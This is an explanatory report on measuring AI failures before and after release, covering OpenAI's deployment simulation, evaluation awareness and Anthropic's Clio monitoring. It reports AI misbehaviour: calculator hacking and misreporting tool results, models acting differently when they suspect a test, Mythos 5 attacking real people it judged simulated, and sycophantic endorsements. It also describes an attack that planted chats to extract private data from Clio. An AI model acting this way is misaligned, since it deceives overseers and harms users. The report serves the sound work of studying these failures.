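In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (July 2026), Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas proposed using the same fraction to decide when software is ready for release. They treat each report from a beta test as a random user's encounter with a defect, so the share of one-off defects becomes an upper bound on the chance that a user will meet a defect the testers missed. They argue that defects hidden behind other defects aren't a problem, because a user has to get past the first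 defect to reach the second, so the second can't affect more people than the first.

Their own simulation shows that the term "upper bound" needs careful interpretation. They assumed 20 equally common defects, drew many random samples of user encounters, and compared the estimate with the true missing mass.

| Encounters in the sample | Average estimate | Average true missing mass | Samples in which the estimate was high enough |
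|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

On average the estimate is a little too high, as expected from theory. But a company runs one beta test, and with 25 or 50 encounters the bound holds only slightly more than half the time.

The 89% is less comforting than it looks. In about that share of the samples of 100 encounters, testers had already met all 20 defects, so any estimate would have been high enough. In the other samples they had missed at least one defect, so the true missing mass was 5% or more. The estimate could reach 5% only if at least five defects had appeared exactly once, and on average fewer than one did. So the estimate was too low in nearly every sample where users were still at risk. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas accept that the estimate is noisy and suggest adding a margin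 for sampling error, which a company should do.

The method also needs data on actual encounters with defects, such as automatic crash records. People seldom report defects, and a bug tracker that keeps one entry per defect would make each one appear to have occurred only once.

### Deciding when to stop testing

Developers don't usually fix the size of a test in advance. They look at the results and test more if they are worried. This invalidates an ordinary confidence bound, because someone who checks often enough will eventually see a low number by luck and stop. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the missing mass that stays valid however often the developer checks.

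The method works like a betting game. Suppose the developer wants to be confident that fewer than 10% of sessions will contain a new type of failure. A gambler starts with $1. Every session without a new type multiplies the money by 1.05, and every session with one multiplies it by 0.55. If the true chance of a new type is exactly 10%, the game is fair, since 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. If the chance is higher, the gambler loses on average. In both cases, the probability that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, so if it does, the developer can stop with 95% confidence. This would take 62 sessions in a row with nothing new. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, because early sessions usually contain many new failures.

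Li, Hays and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents. A language model looked for failures, and a program grouped them into 538 types. The missing mass, or the chance that the next session would show a new type of failure, began at around 15% and fell slowly. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that it was below 10%. A test that relied partly on automatic labels needed only 896 checked labels, but 8,943 sessions.

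### What the estimates assume

A sample can only describe the kind of use it came from. Li, Hays and colleagues can correct for a difference between test tasks and real ones if the developer knows how much more or less common each task will be. Before a release, the developer can only guess, and a wrong guess can badly distort estimates of rare events. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of scores can be almost identical by the usual statistical measures and still have very different worst cases once the deployment is large enough. Drawing the test prompts from past conversations helps, but the way people use AI changes over time.

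Graders also have to recognize the failures. If they notice only half of the bad answers, a test of 1,000 prompts that finds no failures puts an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate, not 0.3%. If they don't regard a behavior as a failure at all, the test can't measure it, so a larger A/B test would not have exposed GPT-4o's flattery. The coding-agent experiment had a similar weakness, because its judge examined only the 1,033 sessions that had already received low scores. The researchers counted all the others as free of failures, so an agent that finished the job and quietly deleted somebody's files could have gone unnoticed. When failures are rare, false alarms from overly suspicious graders soon outnumber them.

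The estimates also don't account for severity. The 40 one-off types in the pile of 10,000 reports might include a rude joke and a fatal dose of painkillers, and each adds the same 0.01% to the missing mass. A company can give more weight to serious types it has seen, but not to those it hasn't. Li, Hays and colleagues point out that if an event too rare to detect can cause unlimited damage, no amount of sampling can put a limit on the expected harm. That is a good reason for developers to test directly whether a model could help build a weapon, as OpenAI does in its frontier risk checks, instead of waiting for someone in a random sample to ask.

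## Can a company simulate a release with past conversations?

A company with a popular product can estimate what people will ask its next model from records of what they asked the last one. In June 2026, OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it had started replaying past ChatGPT conversations with unreleased models. The method, which it calls deployment simulation, is meant to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use.

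### Replaying a conversation

Suppose the company behind the homework helper wants to switch to a newer model. It picks conversations at random from last month's records, and one of them is the girl's. It keeps everything up to her question about painkillers, deletes the old answer and everything after it, and has the new model answer instead. It does the same with 100,000 other conversations, most of them about schoolwork. This lets the company test the new model on questions like hers without anyone having to think of them in advance.

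OpenAI's procedure, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, works the same way. Staff draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations, so each topic appears about as often as it does in real use. They keep the conversation up to that message and have the unreleased model write the next answer, under conditions as close as possible to the live product's. They regenerate only one answer per conversation, because simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

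An automated audit then searches the new answers for kinds of misbehavior not yet on the company's list, and staff add any that matter. For each kind, they write instructions for an automated grader and finalize them before measuring anything. The share of answers the grader flags is the forecast. If it flags 20 of 100,000 answers for harassment, the company should expect harassment in about 0.02% of answers after the release.

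Once the model is public, staff run the same graders on real conversations with it. They check whether any new kind of misbehavior has appeared, whether each known kind became more or less common as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were. Using the same graders before and after release makes the rates comparable, but it also hides the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of all harassment in both sets of answers, the forecast can still look accurate even though both rates are too low.

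Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven were kinds of content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hate, help with violent crime, and replies that encourage emotional reliance. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. They made forecasts for the last three releases, but did so in retrospect for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

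### More or less common?

The simplest forecast that is useful for a release decision is whether a behavior will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a type of test OpenAI already used, which consists of real messages that had drawn bad answers from earlier models. This test covers nine of the categories, so three releases gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

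Three of the older test's six misses on large changes were for extremism. None of its prompts drew an extremist answer from any of the models, so its score stayed at zero while the real rate changed, and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. On the other ten large changes, the simulation was right nine times and the older test seven. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the older test nine. The simulation does seem better at spotting large changes, but the evidence is 13 cases, and the three extremism cases involve rates of no more than five answers in 100,000.

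The older test can mislead because it measures how a model handles the hardest messages. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the test, while the rate in real conversations fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 answers. This can happen when a model gets worse at resisting difficult requests but better at handling easy ones, which are far more common.

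### How often?

The simulation also forecasts how often each behavior will occur. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories at three releases), the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a behavior occurs 10 times in 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7.

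The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. Invented facts appear in hundreds of answers per 100,000 and extremism in a handful, so a forecast based only on knowing this can correlate well with the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.87 for the simulation, and about the same for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

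This no-change forecast was the hardest to beat. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but not on average. The statistical test gave p = 0.66, meaning a method with no real advantage would do at least this well about two times in three.

A few of the GPT-5.4 rates, per 100,000 answers, show how uneven the forecasts were.

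| Behavior | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools, which means misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result, more than tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. A company mainly needs a warning when something is about to change, so these results are more encouraging for OpenAI than p = 0.66 suggests. But before the release, the company doesn't know which categories will change, and it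 can't tell a real warning from an error in the simulation.

The simulation's failure on emotional reliance is worrying. OpenAI had been testing for emotional reliance since October 2025, yet the simulation did not indicate that answers encouraging it were about to become much more common.

The researchers publicly registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The published forecasts are the April ones. The March forecasts had a smaller advantage over the older test, and it could easily have been luck (p = 0.13).

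The team also reports finding two mistakes after seeing the results, both of which had made its method look better by comparison. One had made the older test look worse. The other was a transcription error in GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts, 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the no-change forecast look worse. With both corrected, the simulation's advantage over the older test was borderline (p = 0.047), and the researchers warn against treating it as confirmed.

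### Why calculator hacking went wrong

In calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

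An error like this can have two sources. People may ask the new model different things from what they asked the old one, or the replay may differ from the live product, for example in how its tools respond. To separate them, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. Any gap between that replay and the real rate must come from the replay conditions, because the model and the conversations are the same. The difference between replaying GPT-5.4's conversations and replaying GPT-5.2's comes from the change in conversations. The two errors multiply:

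forecast ÷ real rate = (replay of new conversations ÷ real rate) × (replay of old conversations ÷ replay of new conversations)

A good forecast doesn't prove that the simulation was realistic, because errors can partly cancel. Suppose a behavior really occurs 20 times per 100,000 answers, but replaying the new conversations gives 10 and replaying the old ones gives 15. The replay conditions halve the rate, but the old conversations raise it by half, so the forecast of 15 is too low by a factor of only 1.33.

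For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the replay conditions. If those had been perfect, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the answers with different software from the live product's, a problem they have since addressed. This is encouraging, because a company can improve its own software more easily than it can predict its users. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the errors, so the next forecast OpenAI publishes before a release will be a better test of it.

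Timing causes errors too. For the typical category, the rate of misbehavior varied more while one model was in use than between successive models, perhaps partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the system prompt. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

### Can a replay find a failure nobody has thought of?

Williams and colleagues ran their automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and report that the audit would have found calculator hacking before the public release. They know of no other important new form of misalignment (behavior the developers did not intend) in the ChatGPT conversations they studied.

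This is only one success, and it was an easy case because OpenAI already knew about calculator hacking when it ran the audit, and calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most common misaligned behavior in the study. The researchers describe the result as "limited positive evidence".

They also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new form of misalignment above a rate of about 0.003%, and an audit of some 700,000 real conversations after the release found none. That conclusion depends on the audit catching every behavior that appears at least ten times in the sample, and one known case isn't enough to establish that it does. The threshold is also high for a product this large. If it applied to all of ChatGPT's roughly 4.4 billion daily messages, a behavior just below it could occur more than 100,000 times a day.

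Sycophancy is not among the 20 categories. If OpenAI had replayed past conversations using the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the flattering answers would almost certainly have appeared, but the audit would have flagged them only if flattery counted as a fault.

### Models that recognize a test

Replaying real conversations can also make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. Many models can recognize tests, an ability known as evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only because it recognizes the test, it will look safer than it is.

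To measure how recognizable different tests are, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and judge whether each came from real use or from a test. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The tests were recognizable mostly by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests came largely from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

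Real conversations give a model few signs that it is being tested, because nobody wrote them as tests. Messages from people who wanted help with a rash or a spreadsheet contain the irrelevant details, spelling mistakes and changes of subject that test writers tend to leave out.

A model can recognize a test without acting on it, so the researchers also looked at its chain of thought. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was probably being tested for misalignment in 1.2% of cases in one group of these tests and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. They counted metagaming as well, OpenAI's term for reasoning about how a situation is graded, rewarded or overseen. It occurred in 62% to 76% of the misalignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

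Models have since become more alert to tests. On December 2, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published findings from its pre-release tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of runs of one such test. The figure isn't comparable with GPT-5.2's 5.4%, because it comes from a test rather than real use and counts runs in which the model considered the possibility, not just those in which it concluded that it was being tested. But it shows that the institute could learn little from that test about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect it's being tested.

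Anthropic has its own measure of evaluation awareness, based on readings of the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of the company's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behavior, or even whether it makes the model look better or worse. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in the model's predecessor.

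### Awareness can make a model look worse

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings when acting as agents. They compared the results with the models' behavior in similar situations during real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). People usually worry about the reverse, that models will behave better when tested.

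What the models thought the test was for seems to explain this. Overall, they respected the warnings in 46.1% of attempts. The rate was 61.3% when they correctly guessed that the test was about warnings, and 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because a suspicious model treats a genuine warning as a trick. In a separate experiment, telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models is a small sample.

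A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026, during a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to count bad behavior as evidence against a model even if the model believed nothing was real.

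### Agents that use tools

Replaying a chat is fairly simple because the model only has to write a reply. Replaying an agent's task is harder because the agent may make hundreds of tool calls to read files, change code and send requests over a network, and each result depends on the state of systems that have since changed. Recreating that state exactly is often impractical. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would be dangerous because the test itself might leak data or cause other damage it was meant to predict.

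OpenAI's answer is to have a second language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, the second model writes what the tool would probably have returned. Left to itself, it isn't very convincing, so Williams and colleagues gave it four aids:

- the original transcript, so that a repeated command gets the same result, including any outage that the first agent ran into
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it can run commands that need no outside systems
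- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. They showed a judge model, based on GPT-5.4, one real and one simulated ending to the same task and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, almost the 50% expected from guessing. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's own tasks with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehavior were close to the real ones. Replaying the same tasks with GPT-5.5 suggested that the newer model would misbehave more in most categories.

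The judge was no more capable than the model that simulated the tools, and a newer agent might notice things that both missed. In December 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that deployment simulation has the same problem with evaluation awareness as its fixed tests, because inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal that the setting is artificial. So the low detection rates for replayed chats don't carry over to agents, where evaluation awareness is now most likely to matter.

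Neither Anthropic nor Google seems to have published both a forecast of this kind and a check of its accuracy, but other companies are doing related work. The Brazilian digital bank Nubank simulates conversations with its AI customer-service agents before it releases changes to them. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the simulations have caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration. Nubank replaces any tool that could change something, such as a customer's account, with an imitation that returns made-up results, so the simulations can't show what would happen in the bank's real systems. It then tests the surviving versions on live customers. Batches of 100 can reveal common errors but are too small to estimate the rate of a rare one.

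### Can outsiders do it?

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's conversation records, so Williams and colleagues tried their method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum used to test forecasts of rare failures. WildChat's creators gathered the conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published.

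Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more in a given category, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. Even this weak result is surprising, because the conversations are two or three years old and come from people who knew that strangers might read them.

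Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full chain of thought, which OpenAI's graders use to detect dishonesty. For example, a statement counts as "invented facts" only if the model's reasoning indicates that it is false. Without the chain of thought, the average error on the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, which could be due to chance.

WildChat may be an unusually good guide to OpenAI's models because it consists of conversations with earlier OpenAI models. Nobody has shown that it works as well for Claude or Gemini. To make a forecast, an outsider also needs access to the unreleased model. Without it, they can use WildChat only to compare models already on the market.

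### Conversations the simulation leaves out

OpenAI's data has large gaps. It covers only users who let the company use their chats to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also excluded temporary chats, the accounts of large businesses, all use of the models through other companies' products, and, for technical reasons, every conversation with an attached file. The sample would therefore not include the girl's conversation, since the homework helper runs on another company's model, or that of a pupil who uploaded a photograph of the worksheet to ChatGPT. People may well choose temporary chats for the subjects on which a bad answer would do most harm.

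The method can also miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that look risky and then correcting for the imbalance, much as Kim and colleagues did with their mathematics problems. Until then, they want companies to keep using red-teaming and other targeted tests for the worst dangers.

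Replaying past conversations doesn't help with a feature that didn't exist when they took place. The forecasts for the GPT-5 series cover fairly similar models, released within months of one another and used in much the same way. When OpenAI introduced dots, agents that can sign in to a user's accounts and pay for purchases, its records of ordinary chats contained no requests for a dot to do either. Those chats could show how the underlying model talks about money, but not how often a dot would buy the wrong thing.

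## What does monitoring of live use reveal?

Once a system is public, its developer can study production traffic, the conversations and tasks that real users send, instead of guessing what people will ask. Companies use this traffic both to measure problems they have already defined and to discover problems that nobody has defined. For example, the company behind the homework helper could build a classifier, a program that labels messages, to count answers about medicine doses. But it would build one only if somebody had already thought of a pupil asking about painkillers in the middle of a biology worksheet.

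Finding unanticipated harms would normally mean reading conversations without deciding in advance what to look for, but no team can read billions of messages a day. So companies have AI models summarize and sort the conversations, and staff look through the results for anything odd.

### How Clio sorts conversations

The best-documented tool for this is Anthropic's Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five stages.

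First, a small, cheap model reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as what the user wants. In one example from the public WildChat collection, a user asks why their crew in an online game would want to play ranked matches while the top crews are online. The model summarizes this request in one sentence and is instructed to leave out anything private.

Next, another program turns each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar lists, so if each list is treated as a point on a map, summaries about gaming tactics lie close together.

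The third stage groups the points with an old algorithm called k-means. Staff choose the number of groups, k, which can run to thousands. The algorithm places k centers among the points, assigns every point to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. Each round reduces this total:

sum over all conversations of (distance to the nearest center)²

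K-means divides conversations into k groups whether or not natural groups exist. Tamkin and colleagues think conversations mostly don't fall into natural groups, because different kinds blend into one another.

A larger model then reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and a description. It titled the gaming question's cluster "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings". Finally, the model arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that staff can start with a few dozen broad categories and open the interesting ones. At the top level, the gaming question falls under "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment", a title too broad to reveal what the person had asked.

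The researchers estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, nearly all of it for the first stage.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats in 15 languages, covering 20 broad topics. Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. But the researchers had supplied the 20 topics, so the score measures how well Clio sorts conversations into known categories. Discovery requires Clio to find the categories itself, and they assessed that only qualitatively. On a second set of chats about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%, probably in part because Claude was evasive about the material and some categories overlapped.

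Staff also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left some out.

### What Anthropic's safety staff found with it

When Clio is used for research, it discards clusters with too few users or conversations, and a model removes any clusters that contain private information. Anthropic's safety staff use Clio without these two protections, and a small number of authorized people can trace results back to accounts.

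Their first use was to catch coordinated abuse. Clio showed a large cluster of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless on its own, but they came from a network of automated accounts producing spam, which Anthropic banned. As with the flood of AI-written submissions to magazines, the harm was visible only when many cases were viewed together. Clio also exposed accounts that shared one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude.

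The second use was to monitor periods of higher risk. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Staff accepted that they couldn't foresee every way this might fail, so they ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude had used a computer. They did the same for conversations about politics and voting before that year's US elections. Most of the election activity they removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules already banned.

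Tamkin and colleagues present these searches as a way to find "unknown unknowns", but their published examples are almost all new patterns of behavior that the rules already covered. They don't name a type of harm that Anthropic first learned of from Clio. That may be because companies keep such findings private, or because new types of harm are rarer than new ways of causing known ones.

The third use was to check the classifiers that flag harmful conversations. Claude rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and staff compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), but the classifiers often flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters and requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés contain so many personal details. They often missed translations of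 sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of requests for "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. Because staff judged the classifiers against Claude's ratings, this check can't reveal a harm that both Claude and the classifiers overlook.

Clio would probably have missed the girl with the headache. Her conversation was mostly about the liver, so a one-sentence summary would describe it as biology homework. Even a perfect summary might not help. If the helper gives a wrong dose in 1 conversation out of 250,000, a sample of 100,000 has about a one-in-three chance of containing even one case, and one case is too few to form a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for rare but serious events, such as a single example of extreme misuse.

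### Why clusters are bad at counting

Anthropic still uses the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. In 2026 the company let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each design a study of about 250,000 conversations, which the researchers saw only as clusters and totals. According to Anthropic (2026), the Stanford group found that people delegated consequential work, such as legal or financial questions, in over half of the conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves.

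Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns these researchers not to use clusters to estimate how common a harm is. If a question tells Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however small. The instructions for writing cluster titles also favor clear descriptions of harm, so a cluster of conversations in which Claude agreed with people might be labeled "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. The accuracy figures from 2024 apply to the topic of a conversation, not to judgments about Claude's behavior or the user's feelings.

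For counting, Anthropic recommends a classifier with fixed categories, including one for "nothing notable". Clusters can then show what each category contains.

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps over hours or days. Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, a report from the security firm Rival, argues that having a language model read every record costs too much at that volume. Taxi instead clusters the steps by their embeddings and uses a language model only to name the clusters. Engineers can also search the full text. The aim is to find faults that raise no error message, such as an agent exceeding its task or repeating a useless step thousands of times. Once engineers understand a fault, they can write a check that flags it whenever it returns. Dar admits that clustering long text is hard and that old categories may not fit new behavior well.

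### Measuring a newly defined harm

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, call an interaction disempowering if it gives people false beliefs about reality, replaces their own value judgments, or leads them to act against their values. They used Claude to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for the potential to do each of these. Severe potential was most common for distorting someone's sense of reality, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters.

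In some clusters of these conversations, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote romantic messages for users to send. Some users sent these messages and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Usually, though, a transcript doesn't show what the user did next, so the study mostly measures potential harm.

Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than average. Similar ratings had misled OpenAI when it approved the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

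Moderate or severe cases also became more common in this feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but Claude or the mix of people who send feedback may have changed.

### OpenAI's figures on mental health

OpenAI published its own estimates in October 2025. The numbers of people and messages below assume 800 million weekly users, as Platformer did, and 18 billion messages a week, as Gizmodo did.

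| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages | Messages a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

To produce these figures, OpenAI first mapped the types of harm, then looked for them in tests, live conversations and user research. It wrote taxonomies, detailed guides to the signs of each problem and to good and bad replies. It asked outside clinicians to review these guides, then retrained the model and measured again. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's.

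Pairs of clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply from ChatGPT was desirable. They were not judging whether the user was psychotic or suicidal, so their agreement doesn't show how accurate the prevalence figures are. Much of the agreement could also be due to chance. If clinicians reject half of the replies, two of them judging at random would agree 50% of the time, and 74% is about halfway from there to perfect agreement. If they reject only a fifth, they would agree 68% of the time by chance.

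OpenAI also estimated that the October model gave 65% fewer undesired replies than the August one in live conversations about psychosis, mania and similar symptoms, 65% fewer about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% fewer about emotional reliance. But OpenAI used the same taxonomies to train the model and to measure it. If a taxonomy contains errors about what helps someone in crisis, the model's score can improve without its replies helping people more.

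### Why the figures move

OpenAI warned that its estimates "may change materially" as its methods and users change. One reason is that they depend on the definition used. The 0.15% of users counted for suicide risk showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, while the 0.05% of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Under the broader definition, the share of users would have been at least as high and probably higher. The estimates also depend on the period, since a monthly count would include people who were in distress in only one week of the month.

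Another reason is that errors matter more when a condition is rare. Suppose that 700 out of a million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a classifier catches 90% of them (its recall) but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 630 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, is only 39%. It flags 0.16% of users, more than twice the true 0.07%.

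A company that knows its error rates can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

However, the corrected estimate is very sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If staff wrongly believe that the rate is 0.08%, the formula gives 0.09%, and if they wrongly believe it is 0.12%, the formula gives 0.05%. To tell these rates apart, they would need to check many ordinary conversations by hand. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, but its announcement gives neither precision nor recall.

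In hospital records, staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center found 28 patients whose use of a chatbot had made their condition worse and who had trouble telling what was real, according to Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026). That was 0.013% of everyone who had received psychiatric care there. Neither this figure nor OpenAI's 0.07% shows how many people a chatbot has made ill, because OpenAI's also includes people whose illness has nothing to do with ChatGPT, and the hospital's leaves out anyone whose doctor never asked about chatbots.

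### Updates since October 2025

OpenAI's later publications on the subject have focused on how the model replies rather than on how many users are in distress. Its February 2026 mental health update gave no new prevalence figures. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported that newer models followed OpenAI's policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

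Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames much of the public's ignorance on the companies' deliberate secrecy. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its estimates, but outsiders can't check them without access to the conversations.

Simulated conversations and live monitoring can also give different results. In OpenAI's tests on difficult simulated conversations, the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it was replacing. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that live experiments showed no increase in undesirable replies. The company released the model and promised to keep monitoring it.

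The live result may be right, since the simulated users were deliberately difficult. But a live experiment can easily miss a rare failure. If, for example, 0.05% of messages show signs that the user may be suicidal and the old model replies badly to 1% of them, it gives five bad replies per million messages. A new model that failed twice as often would give ten, and a million messages per model would usually be too few to distinguish the difference from chance. OpenAI doesn't give the size of its experiment.

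### What privacy costs

The more closely a company looks at conversations, the more private information it handles. Clio was meant to reduce this problem by showing staff only summaries. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by adding their own chats to the data. They worked out an invented patient's medical condition from the published summaries in up to 65% of cases, and were almost never wrong when they named one. However, they already knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and the patient's chat was always in the data, whereas a real chat would first have to be picked for a random sample.

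Anthropic has acknowledged the general risk but considers such an attack impractical because outsiders don't know in advance when the company will take a sample or what a study will ask. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design beforehand. Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks with the clusters from the 2026 studies, and they identified nobody. But the specialists worked from the finished clusters, so their result is weak evidence of what an attacker who can plant chats could learn.

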